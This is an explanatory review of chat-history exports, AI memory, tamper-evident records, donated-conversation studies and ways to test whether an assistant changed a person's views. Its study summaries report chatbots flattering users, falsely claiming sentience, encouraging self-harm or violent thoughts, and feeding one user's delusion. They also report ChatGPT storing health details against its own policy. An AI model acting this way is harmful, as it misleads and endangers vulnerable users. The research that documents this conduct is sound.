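To keep an entry correct, a memory system must detect that something has changed and then work out the new value. After the definitions were changed, a system that never checked for changes got 7.5% of the affected definition-based entries right. Another system detected nearly every change and had the model, Qwen3.5-9B, derive the entries again, but only 6.7% were right because the model usually derived the wrong value.

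Four open-weight models, used in the same way, correctly re-derived at most 25% of changed definition-based entries. Exact calculation by a program got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to exact calculation, at 91.8%, when given every relevant record, but a single entry took up to 44,357 tokens. Someone who wants to count encouraging replies in a merged record would therefore be safer having a model label each reply and an ordinary program count the labels.

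Replacing the model did less harm. In the three main tests, at least 97% of the answers that were correct before the switch stayed correct. Of the 41 entries that failed, 32 depended on definitions.

Xu and colleagues also tested an export to Portable Memory. The memory stayed as accurate as the original if the export included its "keys", the data the system uses to detect changes. Without the keys, the imported memory detected no later changes. Both results follow from the design of the test, and the two programs shared a data model, so the test provides little evidence about moving memories between rival products.

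In a smaller test with five synthetic people, the researchers made two sources disagree about a contact, so the correct response was to give no answer. Every version of their own memory system gave one anyway. A merged memory could have the same problem if two assistants had reached different conclusions about the person.

In the five-person test, the researchers also withdrew one agent's permission to use certain data, then asked questions it should no longer have answered. Using memory without keys, the agent still answered 94.8% of them. Using memory with keys, it answered 63.0% (margin of error 42% to 76%) and blocked 36.0% of the questions it should have answered. A system that stored no derived memories and searched the permitted records afresh each time answered only 3.2% of the forbidden questions.

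The study used imaginary people with tidy records and was not about influence. But it suggests that withdrawing an assistant's access to a transcript may achieve little if the assistant keeps conclusions drawn from it. The person should treat the transcripts as the lasting record and regenerate any summaries from them.

### Alteration and omission

Someone might want to show a merged record to a court, a clinician or a researcher. Exports are usually text files that anyone can edit, so the person could have altered an entry, for instance by changing "wait" to "resign" in A's reply. They could also have left out a conversation, such as one in which A advised caution. Several techniques can reveal alterations, but none can prove that the record is complete.

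A checksum reveals accidental damage, but someone who edits the file can calculate a new checksum to match. A hash chain offers more protection. The software hashes the first entry, includes that hash when hashing the second, and so on to the last entry. If someone edits the tenth of 48 conversations, every hash from the tenth onwards changes.

The person could change an entry and recalculate the whole hash chain, so someone else, such as a lawyer or a timestamping service, needs to hold a dated copy of the final hash. Anyone can then check whether the file has changed since that date, but not whether the entries were accurate when the person added them or whether the person left out a conversation.

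A provider can give better evidence of where the text came from by signing the export with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the export came from that provider and has not changed. According to White's *The Future of Pi*, Inflection built signatures into Pi's export so that other AI services could accept the file with confidence.

If the signature covers the whole file, it also reveals whether someone later removed a conversation from it. But the person could delete the conversation from their account before requesting the export, and the provider would then sign an incomplete history. A provider could show that conversations are missing by signing a count of all those ever held in the account, including deleted ones. The count would not reveal a second account or a conversation with another company's assistant.

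Merging can also break signatures, because converting a signed file changes its contents. The person's software can sign the new version, but the new signature shows only that the person had the text, not that the provider's system wrote it. *The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026), another IETF draft, therefore requires anyone who re-signs an entry to attach a note stating the claimed original author and whether anyone had verified that claim.

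In the first version of Ferro's format, a forger could sign an entry with their own key but name someone else as the author, and the entry would still pass the check. The second version rejects such entries. Whatever format the person chooses, they should keep each provider's original signed file with the merged one so that readers can compare them.

An authentic memory entry may not have affected a reply, and exports rarely show which memories the assistant received. *Memory Projection Records* (2026), also an IETF draft, treats whether a stored memory is authentic and what context a system delivered as separate questions.

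If a provider does not sign its exports, a user can instead show that records came from its site with a proof of the encrypted web session. An ordinary recording of the session proves little, because the browser and the website encrypt their messages with shared keys, and the user could use the browser's keys to forge a reply. With a protocol such as TLSNotary, the user's software shares control of the browser's keys with an independent verifier. The user then cannot forge the site's replies alone, and the verifier does not see the text.

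The user can later reveal chosen passages and prove that a particular website sent them during that session. The reader has to trust that the verifier did not collude with the user. The user chooses which conversations to open and which passages to reveal, so the method does not stop them from leaving things out.

A reader can sometimes find omissions by comparing the parts of a merged record. If a prompt to B contains a pasted passage that matches no reply in the file, a conversation with another assistant may be missing, though the passage could also have come from a website or a friend. A reply whose parent message is absent also suggests a gap. Finding no such signs is only weak evidence that the record is complete, because a careful person could have removed the prompt to B as well.

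How much deletions matter depends on who is using the record. A court may be able to get the provider's own copy, if one still exists. A clinician can ask the patient about gaps and may need the record only to start a discussion. A researcher who combines many people's files has a harder problem, because deletions that make one record understate influence could bias a whole study, even if every file has a valid signature.

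## What have donated chat histories shown about influence?

Donated chat histories provide good evidence of what AI systems have said to people and how people's use of them has changed. They provide some evidence of what ChatGPT records and infers about its users, but very little about whether anyone's beliefs changed. No published dataset appears to combine one person's histories from different providers, so these studies cannot measure influence across systems.

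### From request to analysis

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users as data donors through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The donors requested their data from OpenAI and uploaded the files to the researchers' website. They received $5 for their conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files. The researchers left out the file with names and contact details. The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 825,672 exchanges (a prompt and its reply) from December 2022 to January 2026.

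The researchers based this method on the European right of access, but half of the donors lived in the United States and may have used OpenAI's export tool instead. The method's main advantage is that donors had most of these conversations before anyone asked for them, so they could not adapt them for researchers. Users of the chatbot behind WildChat, a public dataset, know in advance that others will see their conversations. WildChat's heavy users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 in InVivoGPT, although the two services also differ in other ways.

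Removing names does not make a chat history anonymous. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support that also used donated histories, warns that a long history may still identify its author through context. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, stored no conversation text. Participants uploaded a ChatGPT or Claude history to a web tool, which sent the text to Google's Gemini for labelling and then showed them charts of their own use. They could then download a file containing only labels, dates and totals, inspect it, and decide whether to donate it. This kept the text from the researchers, but Google, another AI provider, still had to process it.

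Donation studies lose many people. Of the 932 who started Cheng and colleagues' survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. The results therefore describe frequent users who were willing to upload years of private conversations, and any of them could have left some conversations out.

Several other studies used donated conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had stored about 80 of the InVivoGPT donors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, and 237 of them also donated conversations. Chu, Wu and colleagues (*When Chatbots Accommodate*, 2026) compared donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, with conversations from a chatbot that researchers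 had set up. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026) collected logs from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically.

| Study | Donors | Material | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | 825,672 ChatGPT exchanges | Regular users in the US and Europe |
| Dash and colleagues | 80 | 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries | Some of the same users |
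| Cheng and colleagues | 52 | 140,834 messages to ChatGPT or Claude | US users who ask AI personal questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 237 | 464,687 Character.AI messages | US adults who had used at least three characters |
| Chu and colleagues | 47 Character.AI, 45 Replika and 110 study chatbot users | About 47,000 messages | Companion app users who chose what to share, and participants in a four-week study |
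| Moore and colleagues | 19 | 391,562 messages | People reporting harm, many from a support group |

These collections are too large to label by hand, so the researchers had AI models label the messages and compared samples of those labels with human ones. In InVivoGPT, two researchers labelled 50 conversations and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that labelled the rest, matched the resulting labels in 70% to 83% of cases, depending on the task.

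Errors like these affect totals less than individual labels. Suppose a model that is right 75% of the time labels the 48 conversations in the example of the person deciding whether to leave a job. On average, it would recognise 24 of the 32 that contained encouragement and wrongly add 4 of the other 16. Its total of 28 would be fairly close to 32, although 12 of its 48 labels would be wrong. Those wrong labels matter less in a study of 300 people than they do to one person who wants to know which conversations encouraged them to resign.

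### What the AI systems said

ChatGPT has come to sound more like a person. In InVivoGPT, 47.1% of ChatGPT's messages contained human-like language, such as "I" or an expression of feeling. That share rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% by the end of the period. The share for users stayed between 20% and 30%, so the change came mostly from ChatGPT.

The measure closest to influence is what Karnam and colleagues call steering. They counted a reply as an attempt to steer if it ended with a follow-up question or a request for information, and counted the attempt as a success if the user took up the suggestion or answered. In conversations with more than one exchange, ChatGPT attempted to steer in 42.9% of exchanges, and about 43% of those attempts succeeded. The share of conversations with at least one success rose from about 11% before OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost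 50% later.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise, but "steering" is a strong word for what was counted. If ChatGPT ends a reply about tax by asking which country the user lives in, and the user answers, that counts as successful steering. An unrequested offer to draft a resignation letter would also count if the user accepted it, though only this offer plausibly changes what the person does next.

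Chu and colleagues studied how chatbots respond when people are vulnerable. They used an AI model to sort users' messages into five types, including distress, requests for help and statements of belief, and chatbots' replies into seven, including practical advice, follow-up questions and agreement. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain a behaviour.

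When users expressed distress with an internal cause, the study chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, offered practical support more often than the companion apps did, by 25 percentage points over Character.AI and 30 over Replika. Replika asked follow-up questions 22 percentage points more often than Character.AI. Over four weeks, the GPT-4.1 chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions, and when the distress was internal it increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere.

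These differences may partly reflect the people and settings. The companion app users chose which transcripts to donate, whereas the others had agreed to chat weekly with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Half of the Replika transcripts had 30 messages or fewer, but the average was 564, so a few very long ones make up most of the total. The labelling model also missed about two-thirds of the replies that human annotators classed as pushback, boundary-setting or referral, so the chatbots did these things more often than the results suggest.

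In chat logs from people who reported harm, Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. In 21.2% of messages, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

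The model that assigned the labels behind these figures agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.57 versus 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. It therefore cannot show how often chatbots say such things to other people, or whether they are less sycophantic in harmless conversations.

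### What ChatGPT stored about its users

ChatGPT's export has no known memory file, but Dash and colleagues recovered memory entries from the conversation file. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool, and the export keeps the tool's confirmation. They searched for these confirmations and followed the parent links back to the saved text and the user's message that led to it. People could use the same method on their own exports to get a history of many of their saved entries.

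The researchers found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 donors. Only 84 entries followed a user's request such as "remember", "note that" or "save". The researchers attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT because the user's message contained no such request.

The 96% figure depends on that list of phrases. "Keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" is a request, but a search for the listed terms would miss it. The terms the paper lists are all English, although most of the donors lived in Europe and some of the memories were in other languages. The true share is probably somewhat lower, but it would take hundreds of missed requests to change the conclusion that ChatGPT usually decides what to save.

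GPT-4o then labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing the especially sensitive kinds, most often about health. About 35% of the donors had health information in memory, although under OpenAI's policy ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o labelled 52% of entries as containing psychological content, such as emotions, desires, intentions or beliefs. One entry recorded that the user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions.

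Two of the researchers checked the personal data labels on 100 English-language entries. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average, so the 28% is approximate. GPT-4o checked its own psychological labels to remove any that the entry did not support. This is weaker evidence than a human check because the model may repeat its mistakes.

The researchers judged 84% of these memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said, which leaves about 330 that were not. The study is therefore better evidence of what ChatGPT stores than of what it infers. The researchers did not test whether a stored memory changed any later reply, so the study does not show whether the note about career decisions made ChatGPT more cautious or more encouraging with that user.

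### How people's messages changed

Over time, the InVivoGPT donors discussed a wider range of subjects with ChatGPT, many of them more personal. The share of conversations about health was 33% larger with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, and the share about mental health was 19% larger. The share about programming was 52% smaller.

Karnam and colleagues also labelled each exchange by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. The share of donors who treated it as a companion at least once in a given month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The share who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% to over 90%.

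Part of this growth may reflect heavier use. Someone who sends twice as many messages has more chances to say something personal at least once, even if their habits are otherwise the same. As a share of each donor's exchanges, companion use grew less, from 5.7% to 9.1%. The monthly figures also cover whoever was active that month, so newcomers could change the average even if no one's behaviour changed.

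Cheng and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each person with their earlier self. They studied subjective personal questions and separated requests for a verdict ("Should I quit my job?") from requests for help with thinking, which leave the decision to the user ("What should I consider before quitting?"). Requests for a verdict also included asking the AI to interpret someone's behaviour, judge whether an action was right, or write a personal message from scratch. The researchers call this using AI as an "oracle".

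The same person's odds of seeking a verdict when asking a personal question rose by 40% a year (95% confidence interval 20% to 63%). Someone who sought a verdict in half of their personal questions at the start would do so in about 58% of them a year later.

Requests for a verdict did not rise significantly as a share of all messages, including factual questions and coding. This was partly because people asked for fewer ghost-written messages. But people used AI much more, so the number of verdicts each person sought grew about 2.3-fold a year.

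Requests to interpret oneself or other people grew fastest, with the odds rising by 76% a year, but this was one of the least reliable labels. Of the 30 messages that Gemini put in this category, one human annotator agreed with the label on 9 and the other on 14. The broader distinction was more reliable, since each annotator agreed with Gemini on 78% of the messages it labelled as seeking a verdict.

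Neither study can show why people's messages changed. New features may have contributed. In InVivoGPT, users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges but only 13.7% of others, and ChatGPT's voice feature became more capable with GPT-4o. Someone who began talking to ChatGPT aloud might have become more personal because they were speaking, regardless of how it replied.

### What people missed about their own use

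Before seeing their results, the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. They tended to overstate how often they asked for help with thinking and understate how often they asked for a verdict, though some may have understood the categories differently from how the model applied them.

In written comments on their charts, 51 participants accepted the analysis as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Nineteen said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but the researchers did not check whether they did. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the use proposed for a user-held record, which is to help people learn about themselves from their own history. However, the charts described the participants' questions and did not show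 how the replies had affected them.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap, though they were not studying influence. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, they measured how often people use AI to answer paid research surveys by matching donated ChatGPT histories with the times when 408 Prolific workers completed studies. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI for this.

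All 408 donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. But even if everyone who said yes was a weekly user, they would make up only 18% of the weekly users surveyed. Some people may have forgotten rather than lied, since the donors used ChatGPT for just 1% of their 712,930 submissions. That low rate is also mildly reassuring about the other studies that recruited through Prolific.

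### Whether beliefs or feelings changed

A change in someone's messages does not necessarily mean they have changed their mind. A person who stops asking whether to resign and starts asking how may have made a decision or may be exploring what resigning would involve. To measure changes in belief, researchers would have to ask people what they believe more than once, and none of the donation studies did this over the course of a donated history.

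Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users once about their feelings, including loneliness and life satisfaction. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower well-being, as did chat donors with a larger share of companion-like conversations. Among everyone surveyed, more intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being, but the researchers did not find this in their analysis based on donated chats. They could not tell whether chatbot companionship made people feel worse or whether people who already felt worse sought it. Donors also chose which conversations to share.

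The transcripts showed how much a survey can miss. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main purpose, yet 92.9% of donors had at least one companion-like conversation. The 92.9% figure needs some caution, because the paper gives 47.8% for people with a different main purpose, which is too low to fit with that overall figure.

Delusions can be easier to trace because people often state them outright. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages, and interviews with many of the same people corroborated the logs. In principle, researchers can use such a log to see when a belief first appeared and what the chatbot had said before then. Claims of sentience and expressions of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether these messages kept people talking or long conversations produced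 them.

Other evidence of harm is less direct. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses people's reports of what happened, some of them second-hand, rather than transcripts. Its researchers judged 102 of the 185 reports to involve delusions. Transcript studies remain rare, and *DelusionEval* (2026) cites only two in its review of research on delusional spirals.

The case of Allan Brooks is especially relevant because it involved two AI providers. In 2025, Brooks spent about three weeks convinced that he had made a major mathematical discovery with ChatGPT's help. He had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). He later gave the New York Times his whole ChatGPT history, which ran to more than 3,000 pages, with 90,000 words from Brooks and over a million from ChatGPT. The reporters sent parts of it to experts in AI and human behaviour, and their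 report also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later published his own analysis of the full conversation.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks began to doubt ChatGPT's claims when nobody responded to him. He stopped believing them entirely after he took them to Gemini, which eventually replied that they were not possible. He then confronted ChatGPT, which answered that none of it was real.

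The published analyses cover Brooks's ChatGPT history, which contains the replies that built up his belief. Gemini's replies, which reportedly helped to end it, were in an account with another company. Someone who had only the ChatGPT file would see Brooks come back with doubts and, unless he mentioned Gemini, would have to guess what caused them.

The case is good evidence that a second assistant can matter, but it does not show that Gemini alone changed his mind. He was already losing confidence when he asked, and the account of why he stopped believing is his own recollection.

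### The search for joined histories

Researchers do not appear to have published any dataset that joins one person's existing histories from different AI providers. Cheng and colleagues' tool accepted both ChatGPT and Claude histories, but they do not report joining the two for any participant. Sehgal and colleagues found that 76.5% of their donors reported using another AI service more than once a month. They did not collect those histories, and they acknowledge that they may have underestimated AI assistance as a result.

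The companion transcripts come closer to recording one person's conversations across systems. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), the study that originally collected them, researchers invited 139 people who had verified their use of companion apps to talk to the study's own chatbot each week. The team could therefore hold the same person's conversations with both a companion app and the study's chatbot. But the chatbot was part of the experiment, and the team paid participants $6.50 a week to use it. Chu and colleagues later analysed the two sets of transcripts separately.

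The BITE browser extension and the LLMartini client could also record one person's conversations with several companies' models, but neither study collected people's existing histories.

The effort required of participants may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Of the 139 people who qualified for Cheng and colleagues' study, 37% requested and uploaded one history and shared the results. If asking for a second history had lost people at the same rate, about 19 would have remained. Providers hold most data on long-term use privately, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), so researchers have few alternatives to asking users for it.

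Histories from other assistants could change how researchers interpret the ChatGPT histories they have. InVivoGPT shows that the share of conversations about programming fell sharply while the share about health rose. The donors may have brought more personal matters to ChatGPT. They may also have moved their programming to another assistant, which would raise the share of personal conversations in ChatGPT even if the number did not increase.

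## Can such a record show that an AI caused a change?

A complete record of what AI systems told someone would not show how the systems affected that person. In the job example, 32 of the person's 48 conversations contained encouragement to resign. If they resign in week thirteen, the encouragement may have persuaded them, or they may have been about to leave anyway and enjoyed hearing that it was a good idea. The record could look the same in both cases. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes more generally that chat records document what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

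The record can sometimes rule out a cause. If the person's first message to assistant A was "I've decided to leave, so when should I tell my boss?", A did not give them the idea, though it could still have strengthened their resolve. To show that A caused a change, we would need to know what the person would have thought over the same twelve weeks without the replies, which nobody can observe directly.

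### A simple model of one person's view

Suppose the person's view each week depends on their view the week before, what each assistant said, offline events and chance:

Vₜ = k + r·Vₜ₋₁ + a·Aₜ + b·Bₜ + c·Cₜ + Oₜ + eₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vₜ | Inclination to resign in week t, from 0 (certain to stay) to 100 (certain to leave) |
| Vₜ₋₁ | The same inclination one week earlier |
| k | A constant that sets the person's usual level |
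| r | The share of last week's view that persists, between 0 and 1 |
| Aₜ, Bₜ, Cₜ | The number of conversations that week in which each assistant encouraged leaving |
| a, b, c | The points that one such conversation with A, B or C adds |
| Oₜ | The points that offline events add or subtract that week |
| eₜ | Chance, including passing moods and careless ratings |

This model is a simplified version of one that *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) develops for medical trials on a single patient. The original does not require effects to add up. The simplified version does, so it assumes that a tenth encouraging conversation moves the person as much as the first, which is probably false.

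Because views persist, influence can outlast the week it happens. If r is 0.8 and one conversation with A adds 5 points, 4 of them remain a week later and 3.2 the week after that.

A user-held record supplies A, B and C. It usually contains no measure of V and little about O, and without those, nobody can work out a, b and c.

### Three obstacles

The person's existing view shapes what they ask. Suppose the three assistants encouraged leaving in 10 conversations during the first six weeks and 22 during the last six, while the person's average inclination to resign rose from 40 to 65. These figures could arise even if a, b and c were all zero, so dividing the 25-point rise by the 12 extra conversations would not show that each added about two points. Someone growing tired of a job stops asking how to get on with their manager and starts asking how to word a resignation letter, and a helpful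 answer to the second question may well count as encouragement. Adjusting for last week's view would reduce this problem, but not if the person changed their mind on Tuesday and consulted the assistants on Wednesday.

Conversations with different assistants also rise and fall together, because people ask around when something is bothering them. Suppose the totals in the example, 18 and 9, came from nine weeks in which the person had two encouraging conversations with A and one with B, and that they had none with either in the other three weeks. If each conversation with A adds two points and B has no effect, the person's view rises by four points in each of those nine weeks. It rises by the same amount if B adds four points and A has no effect, or if A adds one and B adds two. No analysis of these twelve weeks could tell the three explanations apart. Real weeks would not match so neatly,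 but the closer they come to this pattern, the harder it is to separate the assistants' effects.

Copying text between assistants complicates this further. If six of B's encouraging conversations began with text from A, as in the earlier echo calculation, then some of A's influence reached the person through B. An analysis that holds B's replies constant excludes this indirect influence, while one that ignores B includes it, so anyone who asks how much A mattered has to decide whether to count it.

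Some causes never enter the record. If the employer announces a reorganisation in week seven, the news may make the person keener to leave and also lead them to ask all three assistants for advice. The replies would then seem to have caused a change that came from the news. The person may mention the reorganisation in a prompt, but they might not mention that a friend at work has left or that their partner got a pay rise. Better export files would not fix this. A dated diary of events would help, although people can only write down causes they notice.

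### Measuring views as well as conversations

Chat logs rarely contain regular measurements of what a person thinks. Researchers could use an AI model to estimate people's feelings from their messages, but *Long-term Measurements* warns that such estimates are weak unless validated, and that a person who does not mention a symptom may still have it.

Some studies collect both kinds of data. In *Talk2AI* (2026), participants had four weekly conversations with an AI model and answered questionnaires each time. *Beyond Her* (2026) followed 102 people who already used role-play companions. They talked to their companion daily for a week, reported their mood three times a day with emojis, and completed longer questionnaires before the study, after one week and after two. The last questionnaire came a week after the required conversations ended, so it could help show whether a change lasted.

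The person in the job example could do something similar by taking a minute every Sunday, before opening any assistant, to rate from 0 to 100 how inclined they are to resign and note anything important that had happened offline. A fixed day matters because someone who gives ratings only after conversations has no data for the weeks without conversations. However, answering the question every week may itself keep them thinking about resigning.

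With these additions, someone could try to fit the model. But twelve ratings are very few for estimating five unknowns (k, r, a, b and c), and any cause missing from the diary could still distort the answer.

### Experiments and everyday records

Random assignment deals with the three obstacles far better than statistical adjustment. If a coin decides what people are exposed to, their existing views and offline lives cannot influence the decision. *Long-term Measurements*, a review published in August 2026, compares this approach with two others:

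| Method | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Random assignment isolates the effect of one feature, and researchers can combine logs with regular questionnaires | People drop out or behave differently when watched, and most trials last only weeks |
| Field studies | They cover natural behaviour across many people and subjects | Outside events get in the way of causal claims, and providers hold most of the data |
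| Simulated users | Researchers can study dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it | Long simulations become unrealistic and cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data |

A user-held record is field data about one person. It solves the problem of access, since the person already has the data, but it does not show whether an AI caused a change in that person.

The review also explains that dates matter because ten references to mental health problems in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one reference in each of ten weekly conversations could be a sign of danger.

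### The September 2026 personalisation experiment

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalised models affect people differently from other models. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, analysed data from 992 people who each had five daily conversations about relationships, lasting 15 to 20 minutes each. Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their life and personality. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model with no memory, one given accumulated summaries of their earlier conversations, or one given a summary of their questionnaire.

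The table compares each personalised group with the no-memory group using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Conversation summaries | Questionnaire | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the model knew them | 0.67 | 0.79 | Both |
| Closeness to the model, averaged over the five days | 0.03 | 0.08 | Neither |
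| Willingness to act on its advice, after day one | −0.35 | −0.41 | Both |
| Impossible suggestions accepted in a creativity task | 0.05 | 0.07 | Neither |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 | Neither |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23 | −0.16 | Both |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 | Neither |

People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the model or accept more bad suggestions. There were signs of subtler effects. The group with conversation summaries accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (0.17), and the amount they disclosed grew faster from day to day, though they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The questionnaire group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice afterwards than the no-memory group (0.29).

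On day one, the model in the summaries group had no earlier conversations to remember, so memory cannot explain why people were less willing to follow its advice. The researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may have been the cause. Someone who had the transcripts and the memory setting but not the system instructions could easily have attributed the effect to memory.

Closeness rose in all three groups, by 0.19 standard deviations a day, and ratings of the model's competence and usefulness also rose. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group without AI conversations, so this finding rests on a comparison over time, not on random assignment. It also excludes the 108 people who started but did not finish, some of whom may have liked the model less.

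The null results have limits too. The researchers designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3, so it could have missed smaller ones, and it lasted only five days.

An average also doesn't show what happened to any one person. In the no-memory group, closeness rose by an average of about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, but individual trends varied widely. If those trends follow a bell curve, the published estimates imply that closeness fell for roughly a third of the group.

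Participants could also use other assistants during the study. The researchers asked how often people normally used chatbots, and adjusting for this changed none of the main conclusions. Random assignment should also have spread heavy users evenly between the groups, so the comparison is fair. But a participant could have taken the model's advice to ChatGPT the same evening, and the study would not have recorded what ChatGPT said. The experiment therefore measures the effect of personalising one system while participants can still use others. With user-held records, researchers could see what participants discussed with those other systems.

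### Experiments with several AIs

A few experiments have randomly assigned people to hear from several AIs at once. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed factual claims and value questions with three AI agents in a group chat. Participants reported their opinion, from −50 to +50, and their confidence before and after each of four rounds. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two agreed with the participant and one dissented. The third group started like the second, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

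On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. With the gradual switch, confidence rose later and the rise lasted longer, and those participants ended clearly more confident than those who had faced a single dissenter. On value questions, the changes were smaller and less consistent. If the same holds outside the laboratory, three assistants might influence whether someone thinks they could find another job by spring more than whether they want a different life.

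Lee and Lee conclude that agreement influences people independently of content. Their design supports a weaker claim, because participants who faced three opponents also read more opposing arguments than those who faced one.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on prediction tasks, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Another experiment, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), found that groups of agents shifted opinions more than single agents did, and a third, *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), compared one agent with two for emotional support.

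These results make cross-system influence more plausible, but the AIs in these experiments were less separate than they looked. Lee and Lee's three agents all ran on GPT-4o. In *From Dyads to Groups*, a single request to a model generated both agents' messages. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were simple statistical models trained on the same data, with GPT-4o writing their explanations. None of these experiments followed people who used competing companies' assistants in separate accounts for weeks, as the person in the job example does.

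### A trial on one person

A person can run an experiment on themselves to find out whether an AI caused a change in them. Doctors have used such trials since at least 1950, when researchers gave arthritis patients a randomly chosen treatment at each visit (Liang and Recht, 2023, *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*).

Suppose the person wants to know whether assistant A's memory makes them more inclined to resign. They plan a twelve-week trial, pick six of the weeks at random, and switch A's memory on only in those weeks. Every Sunday they rate their inclination to resign. The results might look like this:

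| A's memory | Weeks | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 2, 3, 6, 8, 9, 12 | 44, 52, 48, 54, 58, 56 | 52 |
| Off | 1, 4, 5, 7, 10, 11 | 38, 50, 40, 36, 46, 42 | 42 |

The difference is 10 points, and the person can use a permutation test to find out how easily chance could produce it. There are 924 ways to choose six weeks out of twelve. If memory had no effect, the person would have given the same twelve ratings whichever six weeks they had picked. A program can therefore keep the ratings fixed and calculate the difference for each of the 924 choices. For these ratings, 7 of the 924 give a difference of 10 points or more, so the p-value is 7/924, or about 0.008.

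The smallest possible p-value is 1/924, about 0.001, which occurs only if every rating with memory on is higher than every rating with it off. Both figures are one-sided, so the person must have predicted before the trial that memory would raise the ratings. Taking seven ratings a week would make each week's average more precise, but it would not lower this limit because there would still be only twelve weeks to assign.

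The test remains valid even if the person was already becoming more inclined to resign, though a strong trend makes a real effect harder to detect. The person could reduce this problem by dividing the trial into six pairs of neighbouring weeks and tossing a coin to assign the weeks within each pair. That leaves 64 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.016.

The person would also know when the memory was on, and their expectations could affect their ratings. A friend could secretly turn it on and off for them, but the person might still be able to tell from the replies.

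### When one week's influence lasts into the next

Medical trials on one person work best when a treatment starts and stops acting quickly. *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) analyses trials involving alcohol and assumes that effects last no more than a day, because the body usually eliminates alcohol within 12 hours. The effects of an argument for resigning have no such limit. The argument may be more like a vaccine that confers lifelong immunity, an example given by Piccininni and colleagues. Once vaccinated, the patient can never provide an untreated comparison.

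Such carry-over does not invalidate the test of whether memory had any effect at all, because if memory had no effect in any week, there was nothing to carry over. But a low p-value is evidence only that memory made a difference at some point. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that the average effect could still be zero.

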